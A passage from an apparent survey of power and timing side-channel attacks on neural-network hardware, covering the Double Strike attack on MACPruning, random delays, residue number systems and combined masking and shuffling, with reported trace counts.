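This argument assumes that the attacker can't tell which pixels the chip has skipped. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, January 2026) showed that the power trace reveals which ones were skipped. The program checks whether a pixel is important and, if it isn't, checks a random bit to decide whether to skip it. Important pixels, unimportant pixels that are still processed, and skipped pixels therefore take different paths through the program, and each path leaves a pattern in the trace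 with its own length and shape.

The attacker slides the three patterns along each trace and labels every section with the pattern that fits best. The labels show which pixels entered the running sum, so the attacker can leave the skipped ones out of the predictions. The attacker then cuts out the sections for the important pixels and joins them. Every trace has the same number of these sections in the same order, so the new traces line up and ordinary CPA works again.

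Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version of MACPruning, because the original code wasn't public, and ran it on an ARM Cortex-M4. They attacked seven weights in each of five neurons, using up to 50,000 traces:

| | Important weights recovered | Skippable weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, after sorting the traces | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

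The attack missed only one weight, and it missed the same one with and without the defence, so MACPruning probably didn't cause the miss. In the experiments, the attacker received the correct values of all earlier weights, which prevented mistakes from accumulating. The results therefore show that the defence adds almost no protection for each weight, but they don't show that the attack can extract a whole layer.

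Casalino and colleagues hadn't expected to recover the skippable weights, because they had cut those sections out, but on this processor a weight can still leak during the next multiplication. Both kinds of skippable weight they attacked came just before an important one. If k other skippable pixels lie between the skippable weight and the important one, the chip skips all of them in only one trace out of 2ᵏ, so the attacker needs 2ᵏ times as many traces.

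Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches from the program wouldn't be enough, though they didn't test this. They describe a version that calls one routine to process a pixel and another to skip it, which is meant to hide which pixels are important. The two routines still look different in a trace, so an attacker can identify the important pixels by finding the ones that the chip never skips. At a skipping probability of 50%, an unimportant pixel has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being processed in all of 20 traces. Adding a dummy multiplication for each skipped pixel might make the patterns match, but would lose the time saved by skipping.

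### Random delays and residue numbers

Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, use random delays to hide which activation function a network uses. Without protection, the duration of the calculation reveals the function. The delays made individual timings overlap, but the averages, in milliseconds, still differed by almost the same amounts as before:

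| Function | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 | 6.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 | 6.72 |
| Tanh | 0.52 | 6.81 |

The design passed a leakage test with 5,000 timings for a fixed input and 5,000 for random inputs. But this test compares timings for different inputs to the same function, so it can't show whether an attacker could tell the functions apart. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the delays add roughly 3% to 11% to the running time.

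In 2026, *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* confirmed the weakness with a template attack on a similar design, profiling each function with 10,000 timings. The functions took about 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. About 2,000 timings of an unknown function were enough to identify it clearly. The attack reveals the type of function but not the weights.

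The same study's constant-time versions of these functions are a better solution to the timing leak. The constant-time ReLU is slower than the ordinary version, but the constant-time sigmoid and tanh are faster. Power consumption can still depend on the data.

Delays can also misalign power traces, which makes CPA harder in the same way as shuffling. But Casalino and colleagues list several earlier attacks on cryptographic software in which the attackers recognised the delays in the traces and removed them.

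In a residue number system, the chip represents each number by its remainders after division by several fixed moduli. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 23 becomes 2, 3, 2, and 4 becomes 1, 4, 4. Multiplying each pair of remainders and reducing the result by the same modulus gives 2, 2, 1, which represents 92, the correct product. The chip converts the result back to an ordinary number at the end.

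*Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (2026) represented numbers by their remainders under several moduli in LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on an FPGA. Resistance to CPA rose by up to three times before the conversion back to ordinary numbers and two times after it, with no loss of accuracy. If resistance here means the number of traces needed, an attack that took 40,000 would need 80,000 to 120,000. Unlike masking shares, the remainders contain no randomness, so an attacker who knows the moduli can calculate them for every candidate weight and use them to predict the power consumption.

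### Adding shuffling to masking

Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to their Boolean-masked network in 2021 to hinder second-order attacks, which combine the leaks from both shares. In each layer, the chip starts at a random neuron, continues to the last one, then returns to the first for the rest. This requires only a random starting address, which takes 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops. A full random order would have needed random numbers from a constantly changing range, which are hard to generate in constant time.

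The researchers estimate that an attack would need about a million (1,024²) times as many traces if there were 1,024 possible starting points. A second-order attacker could reduce this factor to about 1,024 by squaring the centred samples at each possible moment and then summing the squares. Summing the samples before squaring would lose this advantage. The whole layer also shifts by the same amount, so an attacker who can locate one neuron in a trace can locate the rest.

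Dubey and colleagues say in their introduction that shuffling raises second-order security to at least 3 million traces. But the tests they report for the shuffled design are all first-order, so this benefit is an estimate rather than a measurement. In one test, they converted 2 million traces to frequencies, because shuffling changes when a signal occurs but not necessarily its frequency, and found no leak. They had also run a second-order test on their original masked design, without shuffling, and found no leak after a million traces. They stopped there because recording 2 million traces took a week.

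As long as the assumptions of a first-order masking proof hold on the real chip, a first-order attack fails however many traces the attacker has. Shuffling has no such proof, because each product still depends on the weight and leaks whenever the chip computes it. Shuffling only multiplies the number of traces an attack needs, by a factor that depends mainly on the number of positions.

On a chip with little noise, shuffling can still increase the number of traces an attacker needs by more than masking does. On the microcontroller that Fillo and colleagues attacked, masking with two shares would multiply that number by only about ten to twenty. Shuffling 784 products would multiply it by 784, even against an attacker who adds up the power at all the moments. But this assumes that the order stays secret, which is also harder with little noise. The chip loads a known pixel along with each weight,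 so the power at that moment can help an attacker work out which pixel it is.

In *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*, Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues (2022) studied when it is worth combining masking with shuffling in cryptographic software. They recommend the combination when random numbers take a lot of computation to generate and there are many independent operations to shuffle, and masking alone otherwise. Neural networks have many such operations. The researchers also warn that neither method is secure without a minimum level of physical noise.

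Combining masking with shuffling can fail in practice. In *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023) used neural networks trained beforehand on traces to break an implementation of the Saber encryption scheme with first-order masking and shuffling. To recover the secret key, they needed 6,168 traces multiplied by the number of times they had to repeat each measurement.
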